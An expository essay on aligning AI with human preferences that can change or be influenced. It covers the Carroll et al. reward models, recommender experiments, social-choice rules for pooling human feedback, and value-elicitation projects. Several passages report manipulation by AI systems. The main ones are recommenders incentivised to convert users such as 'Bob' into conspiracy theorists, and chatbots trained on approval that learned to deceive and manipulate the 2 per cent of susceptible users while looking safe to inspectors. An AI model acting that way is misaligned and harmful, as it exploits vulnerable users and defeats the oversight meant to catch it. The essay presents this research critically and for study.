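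An observer who infers preferences from what people do can mistake errors and lapses for wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the weak chess player, whose moves make him appear to be losing on purpose. Likewise, someone who eats a doughnut after resolving not to appears to have wanted it all along.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a problem that would remain even if the scores were accurate. A system that earns points by satisfying people can also earn points by making them easier to satisfy. Suppose a woman reads about gardening, boxing and local politics, and clicks on four of every ten articles a news app shows her. If she came to care only about one political quarrel, the app could better predict what she would click on, and she might click on eight. Software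 that tries many sequences of articles and repeats whatever gets the most clicks could narrow her interests in this way without anyone planning it.

### A model in which wants can change

Engineers often describe the task of an AI system as a Markov decision process. The system observes the state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, let it change. Their model has five parts:

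- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written *θ*
- *A*, the actions open to the system
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns state *s* and cognitive state *θ* into *s*′ and *θ*′
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in cognitive state *θ* gives to moving from *s* to *s*′ through action *a*

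A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person scores an action, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. A change in *θ* may therefore not be a change in preference by Bowles's test. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a new belief, or a loss of appetite after breakfast, as a change of reward function, but they doubt that current methods can make the distinction.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state, where he starts. He scores the two actions as follows:

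| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Each row also covers what that version of Bob wants for himself in the other condition. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a believer, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he has stopped believing. No course of action is best according to both rows, so the designer has to choose which Bob's preferences to follow.

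Suppose the designer adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, whatever condition he is in at the time. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because natural Bob rates it, and each later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, constant influence earns 100*H* − 200 points and doing nothing earns 10*H*. Influence trails 0 to 20 after two steps but leads 100 to 30 after three, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

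Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, an irreversible change from one to the other, and no randomness. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if it can earn a higher long-run average score after the change than without it. A stronger initial objection from the person only means that the system has to plan further ahead. If the change gains one point per step, an objection worth 1,000 points takes about 1,000 steps to offset.

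To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that always does nothing, and they call the way her cognitive states would change under it "natural evolution". A system influences her if it makes her cognitive states more or less likely to take any other course. If her preferences change as a result, the change is an induced preference shift. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, so a system that acted at random could still influence her.

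It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. A news feed has to show articles in some order, and even ordering them by date affects readers. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use as the default what a site would show if it ranked items by users' votes, and they say this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Choosing which self should judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. Most of them differ in which version of the person scores the system's actions.

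| Objective | Whose scores count | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | It can pay to turn her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in her old preferences, or make her miserable in order to satisfy them |
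| Natural shifts reward | The people she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her to change for the better, and can still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided her preferences evolve as they would have without the system | It often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It can favour tricks that work at once, and it limits what the system can do |
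| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer selects | The designer must know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of whom may prefer inaction | It often allows only inaction |

Many existing systems resemble one of these objectives, although their designers may never have considered the choice. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on human feedback is closer to final reward, since people score a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected them. Carroll and colleagues think this helps to explain flattery, because a reply that wins people over gets a good score whether it informs or flatters them. In Bob's case, final reward makes influence worthwhile from the first step, because only the converted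 Bob scores it, and he gives it 100.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. Suppose a woman originally scores inaction by the system at 5 and influence at 0. Once the system has influenced her, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by five points. Over three steps, constant inaction yields 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences her.

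This calculation assumes that a point from one version of her counts as much as a point from the other. A hedonist might accept the result if the points measured pleasure. But if they only show how she ranks the options, adding them is the kind of comparison across tastes that von Weizsäcker called meaningless. Asking people to adjust their scores doesn't help either. Natural Bob could raise his objection to −100,000 to protect himself, but influenced Bob could raise his scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

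Initial reward scores every outcome by the preferences Bob had before the system could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains nothing by converting him. But if the designer happens to learn Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. If he starts to doubt the theories, it will show him more of them until he stops doubting. Retraining the system every month may not help, because as long as Bob believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

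Lock-in can also harm someone who has done nothing foolish. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup. The person enjoys delivering plates and has no interest in onions, but people in this game come to like whatever they do. If she carried one onion to the pot because it was on her way, she would start to enjoy that job too and spend less time on plates. A robot that serves only her initial preferences would therefore stop her from picking up the onion, even when using it would raise the team's score.

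Satisfying someone's initial preferences may also require changing them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy and is doing nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet he will hate the life, but a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him writing because the earlier Derek would have approved. Natural shifts reward has the same result because Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the system had left him alone, and the preferences he has as a miserable poet don't count.

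Making a system short-sighted prevents only some of this influence. A system that ignores the future can't gain by changing people now for later benefit, but it can still influence them in ways that work immediately. For example, it will use misleading headlines to get clicks, while a system that plans further ahead may avoid them because they make readers distrust the site later. YouTube tried longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning also allows a system to discover slower kinds of influence, such as making viewers dependent on it.

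It may not be obvious whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a platform picks one video at a time, always choosing the one after which it predicts the viewer will keep watching longest, and updates its predictions using the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions become accurate enough, this system will eventually choose the same videos as one that plans the whole session.

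Privileged reward works well if the designer selects the right version of the person. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind. Selecting Bob's natural self seems easy, but for most people the choice needs an argument.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid that choice. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version the person could become must find the system's behaviour at least as good as inaction. If *EU*θ(*π*) is the total score that version *θ* expects from policy *π*, a policy passes when

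*EU*θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*θ(*π* noop) for every *θ* in Θ,

where *π* noop is the policy of always doing nothing. "Pareto" means that the system must also choose a policy that no other passing policy improves on for one version without making things worse for another.

For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each of her possible future selves prefers her own career, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career. It must leave Bob alone, because natural Bob objects to any influence. This protects people from manipulation, but it also lets a single possible self block a change that all the others would welcome. For instance, if a man might become a committed gambler, that possible self would object to any help with giving up gambling.

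Von Weizsäcker's test is even less help with Bob. It uses the tastes a person has at each point to judge only the next step. Bob would refuse to leave whichever condition he was in, so the test can't rank the conditions.

### When the same numbers call for different answers

Carroll and colleagues use another example to argue that no formula of this kind can settle which influence is legitimate. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise, which will give her energy. When she is tired, she scores inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When she has energy, she scores inaction −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

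Diana's numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. Suppose a system has to help whichever of them it meets, and has only the numbers to go on. If its objective favours the self who exists after influence, it will help Diana to exercise but also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If its objective favours the original self, it will protect Bob but won't help Diana to exercise.

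One could object that the model leaves out the facts that matter. The conspiracy theories are presumably false, whereas exercise does give Diana energy. She may also have signed up for a trainer, while Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. If a designer added these facts to the description of each state, the two cases would no longer be identical.

This is a good objection to the claim that the cases are indistinguishable, but it isn't a purely mathematical answer, because the designer must decide that truth and consent are among the facts worth adding, and how much each should count. Someone may consent to a trainer and then regularly regret it, and a sincere teacher may change pupils who never agreed to attend school. Carroll and colleagues also expect developers to find it very hard to record everything relevant in settings as varied as social media, where a system can affect people's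 hobbies, travel plans and politics.

Another suggestion is to treat a person's cognitive state as a fact about the world, so that a single fixed reward function covers every condition they might be in. But that function must still assign a score to a conspiracy video when Bob is influenced. Using influenced Bob's score brings back all the problems of real-time reward, and using anyone else's requires a reason for preferring that person's judgement.

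A system might also treat people's answers only as evidence about preferences that it can't affect. Suppose a robot asks whether a child prefers tea or coffee, the preference is already fixed, and the robot gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. An honest question may move its estimate for tea to 0 or 100 per cent, but the average over both possible answers is still 50, so the robot can't expect the question to shift the result towards either drink. This works for preferences that people already have. But the listener in the first section had no opinion of the band on Friday, so YouTube couldn't have discovered the liking she had for it on Sunday without playing her the songs.

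People also have preferences about how they change. Diana might welcome encouragement to exercise but object to the trainer frightening her with false statistics, even if both got her to exercise. The model can't represent this directly, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring those changes too, which would let a person approve of a change in herself without approving of every way of bringing it about. However, a system that influenced her for long enough might also change these preferences.

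Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. A good doctor or friend does this by knowing the person well and listening when she objects. But an AI system, unlike a friend, could test millions of ways to change someone and keep the most effective.

### Experiments with simulated users

Two experiments tested whether training produces this kind of influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied recommenders that plan many steps ahead. They used records of simulated users' behaviour to train a model that predicted how those users' preferences would change under a different recommender. They then penalised recommenders for causing changes unlike those they considered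 safe, such as the changes they estimated would have happened without interference. The penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

This shows that a designer can discourage preference shifts before releasing a system, at least when the users are simulated. The researchers could check their estimates of these users' preferences because they had programmed how those preferences worked. With real people, a platform would have to estimate preferences from clicks, and a wrong estimate could hide a harmful shift. The penalty also treats natural change as safe. This is a reasonable precaution, but Derek's case shows that it doesn't guarantee a good result.

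In the other experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language-model chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, in settings that included therapy and help with bookings. The chatbots reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to such tactics, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

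Such targeting makes the problem hard to notice. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and an inspector reads 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that none involves a susceptible user, in which case the chatbot would look safe. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and using other language models to filter out bad replies during training. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

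The users were again simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond the same way. It also isn't mainly evidence that chatbots change wants, because a system can raise its score without changing anyone's preferences by finding people who already reward flattery and flattering them. The results do show that training on approval can teach a chatbot to exploit weaknesses its designers never mentioned, which makes Russell's warning more than a theoretical worry.

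### When people change their minds without an AI

To detect whether an AI system has changed people's preferences, researchers need to know how much people's answers vary without its influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, past drinking and past violent crimes.

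Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered to make people less likely to remember them. The researchers analysed the answers of the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time.

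People were most consistent when almost every feature favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when different features favoured different patients. Those whose choices seemed to depend on more of the features tended to be less consistent. A developer who discards unstable answers as noise might therefore ignore the people who consider the most features.

Keswani and colleagues define a person's stability on a case as the share of her answers that match her more frequent choice. Suppose two participants see the same pair of patients ten times, and each chooses patient A four times and patient B six times. The first chooses A four times in a row and then B six times, while the second switches back and forth. Both have a stability of 0.6, although the first may have changed her mind and the second may be guessing.

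The researchers also estimated each person's way of deciding from all 60 answers in a session. These estimates agreed less as more time passed between sessions. Some participants changed by relying on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 per cent higher for participants whose answers and ways of deciding were both unstable than for stable participants.

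A lasting change in someone's preferences may not be an improvement. Someone who stops considering past drinking may have concluded that it is unfair to punish people for it, or she may have grown tired of reading eight features. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they find that one can't tell the two apart from choices alone. A researcher could ask her why she stopped, then ask again after she has rested. If she gives the same reason both times, that is some evidence that she has reconsidered.

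### Loops that involve a whole society

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe the combined preferences of a group. Language models learn common opinions from the writing of millions of people and repeat them to millions of users. Those users' own writing then contains more of the same opinions, which may influence what later models learn. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues propose that this loop could entrench people's beliefs and values and make them less diverse.

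Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with records of how people used GPT models. They found that diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. What people type into a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe or want elsewhere.

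*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a broader danger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions may respond less to what people want, even if no single system sets out to take power. Culture could change in the same way, because songs and ideas would depend less on people to create them and pass them on. The argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and laws or voters could slow the process, but it suggests that making each chatbot respect its own users might not be enough.

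Influence on a group can also be beneficial. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged certain pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and cooperation increased across the whole group. They also point out that societies deliberately shape wants when schools teach fairness or health campaigns discourage smoking. A ban on all influence would prohibit these efforts as well as the conspiracy videos.

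Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits, which they call Constructive Alignment, on how AI systems may change people. They want people's values to stay coherent as they develop, to be soundly based in knowledge, and to be endorsed on reflection. Influence should be bounded to prevent manipulation and should leave people able to act when the future is uncertain. These limits distinguish Bob's case from Diana's fairly well. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's new wants have no sound basis in knowledge, whereas Diana's wish to exercise may meet every condition.

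The limits are harder to apply to the woman who moved from evenings with friends to evenings of online gaming. She has no false beliefs about the game, her wants are consistent, and she endorses them. The game has arguably left her less able to act if it has made her lose the friends she would need in a crisis. That is a reason for concern, and a company could check whether it has happened. If she keeps a few close friends but sees them less often, however, a company can't tell from the limits how much friendship is enough.

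Checking for endorsement is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran note that the way researchers ask about preferences helps to form them. A company that asks its users every week whether they are proud of their progress in a game may strengthen the pride it is trying to measure. It could also ask people who have never played and compare the answers. But non-users of a chatbot that nearly everyone uses would be hard to find, and they might have avoided it because their wants were already different.

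## Combining many people's preferences in AI systems

Millions of people use the same chatbots, and they disagree about what a good reply is. Even if chatbots never changed what anyone wanted, developers would need a rule for combining people's preferences and would have to decide which preferences to count. Economists and philosophers argued about which preferences should count long before chatbots existed.

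### Which preferences should count

The economist John Harsanyi gave utilitarians a famous argument for adding preferences up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, explains how AI researchers use his theorem of 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, so that utility numbers can represent them. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

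*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Harsanyi favoured giving each person's preferences equal weight. He argued that someone choosing for a society, without knowing which member she would be, should assume she is equally likely to be any of them.

The theorem leaves open which of a person's preferences her utility should represent. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning, from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He wanted to count only true preferences, and to leave out antisocial ones that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

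Suppose a man would gain 3 units of utility if a chatbot helped him humiliate a colleague, who would lose 2. Helping him would increase total utility. Bentham could object only by finding further bad consequences, whereas Harsanyi would leave the man's gain out of the sum. Harsanyi argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards the man doesn't require anyone to help him hurt his colleague.

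The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone will have or do herself, from external preferences, about what other people should get. In one of his examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If 40 residents would use the pool, 50 would use the theatre, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes, the theatre wins by 50 to 40 on personal preferences alone. If the admirers' votes also count, the pool wins by 55 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers' interests twice, once through their own votes and again through their admirers'.

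Harsanyi's rule would keep the admirers' preference because it is friendly, while Dworkin's would drop it. But Dworkin's rule would also seem to drop a childless voter's wish for better schools. Dworkin also recognised that personal and external preferences are hard to separate, since a person may enjoy a club partly because it keeps out people she dislikes. He therefore relied on rights to protect people from decisions that external preferences would probably determine.

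In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin introduced the term "preference laundering" for excluding or correcting preferences before they count in a collective decision. Rights, by contrast, can block a bad decision after the count. Goodin also thought people often launder their own preferences. Someone who has to defend a plan in public will probably not argue for it by saying it would annoy her neighbour, because this would persuade nobody.

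AI developers also launder preferences, partly through the questions they ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which is enough if the developer only wants to know what users would enjoy. But the same users might say no if asked whether such a chatbot would be good overall, considering the law and the writers. They suggest that copyright holders might even have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that if most of the people judging replies don't notice certain insults, such as antisemitic tropes, weighting everyone's judgments equally will produce a system that repeats them. One remedy is to give more weight to the people the insults target.

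### The objection from paternalism

Whoever launders preferences may replace other people's judgement with their own. A system does this if it ignores a student's wish to play games all evening because it has calculated that she "truly" wants to sleep. This is paternalistic because it overrules her for her own good. The objection doesn't apply to ignoring the man's wish to humiliate his colleague, which protects the colleague rather than him.

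Harsanyi could reply that the standard is still the person's own, since it is what she would want if she knew more. This works for simple mistakes, but in harder cases there may be several informed versions of a person who want different things. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone has to say what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice. Preferences alone don't answer these questions, so anyone who corrects preferences this way also needs a view of human flourishing.

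Another defence is that leaving a preference out of a collective count doesn't stop anyone from acting on it. The student can still play games in her own room. This defence is good for a town vote but weaker for a chatbot that nearly everyone depends on, because people it refuses may have no convenient alternative.

Defenders can also point out that an unlaundered count isn't neutral, because a developer has to choose which of infinitely many comparisons to ask people to make. Edelman and colleagues say that to find out whether someone values integrity, one has to ask about choices such as whether to tell the truth or be kind, and know that these choices reveal integrity. This shows that developers can't avoid judgement, but it doesn't justify any particular judgement. They can reduce the paternalism by giving people information and asking them again, instead of predicting their answers,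 and by publishing any remaining exclusions so that people can challenge them.

### When the tastes in the count change

Suppose 100 students share a common room and must choose between F, evenings with friends, and R, evenings of online role-playing. Students with F-taste give F a score of 8 and R a score of 4. Those with R-taste give F a 6 and R a 10. The woman who drifted from friends to gaming had the F-taste scores before her tastes changed and the R-taste scores afterward.

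| F-taste students | R-taste students | Total for F | Total for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 720 | 640 |
| 45 | 55 | 690 | 730 |

With 60 students of F-taste and 40 of R-taste, F gets 60 × 8 + 40 × 6 = 720 points and wins. If 15 of the F-taste students acquire R-taste, R wins by 730 to 690. Each conversion lowers F's total by 2 and raises R's by 6, so the totals are equal when 50 students have each taste.

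Now suppose an AI system recommends activities all term and then adds up the students' scores to book the room. If its recommendations convert 15 students, it will book R and can accurately report that R suits the students best, but its own recommendations will have changed the result. If its reward is the students' total satisfaction, it may also have an incentive to convert them, much as the system in the last section had an incentive to convert Bob. Total satisfaction rises only from 720 to 730 when 15 students convert, but it would reach 1,000 if all the students did.

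Harsanyi's and Dworkin's exclusions don't help here, because nobody is malicious and each student is thinking of her own evenings. The hall could leave out the 15 converts, in which case F wins by 600 to 580, or count them by their old taste, which restores the original result. But the other 40 may have learned to like R from an earlier system, and those who prefer F may have learned this from their parents. Excluding every acquired taste would leave almost nothing to count. The hall can at least record the students' scores before the recommendations start and compare the totals from before and after. If the totals favor different options, the hall needs some other reason for choosing, such as whether students who spend their evenings on R have anyone to turn to when they are ill.

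Adding up the scores also requires assuming that one student's point is worth the same as another's. If we halve the scores of everyone with R-taste, to 3 for F and 5 for R, F wins by 525 to 455 even after the conversions, although the halving changes no student's ranking.

### A voting rule inside the training

When developers fit a reward function to many people's comparisons of replies, they treat the comparisons as though one person had made them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another randomly chosen reply.

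Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best-fitting reward function gives higher rewards to replies that win more often. This function makes each reply's predicted average win rate equal to its actual rate, and the predicted rate rises with the reply's reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets every reply have its own independent reward.

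For example, suppose 100 people rank three answers to a student who asks how to spend a free evening. The answers recommend seeing friends, going to a café where friends play games together, or gaming at home. Sixty people rank friends first, the café second and home last. Twenty-five rank the café first, friends second and home last. Fifteen rank the café first, home second and friends last.

| Reply | Wins against friends | Wins against café | Wins against home | Average | Average with a second "home" reply |
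|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | – | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Café | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Home | 15% | 0% | – | 7.5% | 21.7% |

The "friends" reply wins at first. If the developer adds a reworded version of the "home" reply, which people like exactly as much as the original, the "café" reply wins instead (last column). Yet nobody has changed their mind, and 60 per cent still prefer seeing friends to going to the café. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident.

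Researchers have proposed giving less weight to replies that resemble others. In this example, the two "home" replies would together count as one, and friends would win again. But this requires a measure of similarity, and someone has to decide, for instance, whether gaming at home and gaming in a café are versions of the same suggestion.

The Borda count has the advantage of favouring replies that most people find acceptable. Everyone ranks the café reply first or second, while 15 people rank the friends reply last. Critics answer that the method can reward bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. The friends reply wins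 both of its contests, so it comes first with or without the extra reply. Discarding minority choices as noise can therefore change whose preference prevails.

Training can then make a model give the reply with a slightly higher reward almost every time. In the standard formula, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If two replies start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.5 and *β* is 10, the higher-reward reply becomes about 148 times as likely as the other. A user in the minority may almost never see the answer she prefers.

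Comparisons also omit how much people care. If each student in the common room made a single comparison, 60 per cent would choose F. That share would stay the same if those with R-taste scored R 20 instead of 10, but R would then win by 1,040 to 720. Under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Response times may also help.

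Reward functions used in practice can rank a reply above one that everyone prefers. They have to apply one formula to millions of replies, including new ones, so they can't give each reply an independent score. A formula that fits most comparisons well may still get a unanimous one wrong. This violates unanimity, which is one of the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem and which an ordinary Borda count satisfies.

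### Choosing the rule openly

Pooling comparisons already applies a voting rule, so developers might as well choose one deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They propose using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences into decisions, to decide which people give feedback, what kind they give, and how developers combine it.

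The theory offers rules that training methods have mostly ignored. One of them, maximal lotteries, can handle circular majorities like those among Mill's three judges. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other mix of probabilities would beat it on average in majority votes. For the three judges, it would recommend poetry, chess and gardening a third of the time each. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, that applies this idea to a chatbot by training it against other versions of itself.

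If one reply beats every rival, however, maximal lotteries choose it every time, so the 40 people who prefer the café would never get their choice. A developer who cares more about the worst-off users might multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. If one reply is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, the sums are equal but the first has the higher product.

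Social choice theory can show what each rule for combining preferences does, but choosing between majorities and compromises is a moral decision. The theory also doesn't settle whether to count a want that a company has just produced. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and giving the AI a written constitution all fail to give its controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree about morality.

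### Agreeing on norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating people's combined preferences as the goal. They observe that people who compare chatbot replies are usually judging whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not saying what they want for themselves. These judgments are therefore evidence of a standard for the role of assistant. On this view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, lets her values grow without manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others. If she finds a choice hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best.

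AI systems in other roles need other standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. Negotiating standards requires much less agreement than ranking every outcome would. Drivers who want very different things from life, for example, can accept the same rules of the road. Negotiation also avoids having one system optimise everything for humanity, which would concentrate power in whoever built it.

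Standards for people may not apply directly to machines. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, cite studies showing that people don't always judge a human and an AI system alike. Priorities can also differ by role, even within one workplace. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, suggests that nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis, a difference that disappears if developers pool their answers.

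This approach ranks wants that harm others or break agreed rules below the rest. It mostly leaves the remaining wants unranked, so an assistant could help one student see friends and another play games. The negotiators decide where the limits lie, and a large company will usually have more bargaining power than its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest requiring terms that nobody could reasonably reject, or terms people would hypothetically accept. But someone must then judge which objections are reasonable, and people who have come to want what the company sells may not object. Letting each group run its own system avoids some disputes, but not those over things the groups share, such as the students' common room.

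### Values that people can argue about

Edelman and colleagues want both AI systems and institutions to work with thick values, such as honesty or friendship, which both describe and evaluate. They argue that information about what people care about is lost as it passes between institutions. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Improving the recommendation system alone would not help for long if investors still rewarded the company for keeping people scrolling. For this reason, they speak of "full-stack" alignment.

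Edelman and colleagues think a better representation of what people want would separate values such as love and responsibility from passing fads and addictions. It would also record the reasons behind people's preferences. Preferences alone show only that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite. If the first group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and the second wants moderation because it protects people's dignity, they have something to discuss. Edelman and colleagues compare their framework to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves speakers free to choose what to say. But calling one want a value and another an addiction already ranks them. Edelman and colleagues appeal to what most people would recognise as values, so the majority decides which wants count as values unless someone gives an independent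 argument for the distinction. They also concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

One version has had a practical trial. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built what they call a moral graph with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process had these steps:

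1. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the AI should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about meaningful choices she had made herself and what she had paid attention to.
2. It summarised her answers on a "values card". One consideration was whether the AI could help the girl choose without imposing any other agenda. Another was whether it could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.
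3. Participants judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. One value is wiser than another, in this sense, if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because it shows what really mattered about the other.
4. The researchers recorded these judgements as links from less wise values to wiser ones, each for a particular situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues borrow Charles Taylor's idea that a change of view can correct an error in the earlier one. They object to averaging values because it favours what most people already think over what some have learned. In their trial, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had named the women as experts beforehand.

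Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. This is good evidence that people with opposing politics can accept the process, but it doesn't show that the winning values were wiser. The researchers left training a model on the graph for later work.

In the moral graph, participants rank values rather than individual wants. But the researchers decided what counts as a value, and a chatbot interviewer helped put each person's values into words. If most participants had spent years using chatbots that praised independence, they might judge independence wiser for that reason. Researchers could partly check this by changing the interviewer or by comparing heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots.

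Taking part also requires time and organisation. Li warns that communities with weaker social infrastructure may find it harder to make their values known, so participation could deepen inequalities. Paying people for their time and holding interviews in more languages would help with some of this.

### Choices without a best answer

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that even one person's options may not fit on a single scale. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that values, unlike lengths, need not be greater than, less than or equal to one another. Two options may instead be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better nor equal. Suppose a student finds neither an evening with friends nor an evening of gaming better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a free drink to one should make it the better choice. It may not, because the evenings are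 good in such different ways.

The totals of 720 and 640 for the common room depend on the assumption that this never happens. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's alternative, a system that recognises hard choices and returns them to people. If two job candidates were on a par, a recruitment system would alert the hiring committee, whose members would decide which values mattered most in that case. Their decision would also influence how the system treats later candidates. The project began as a one-year study with simplified models, so the system's performance in real decisions is unknown.

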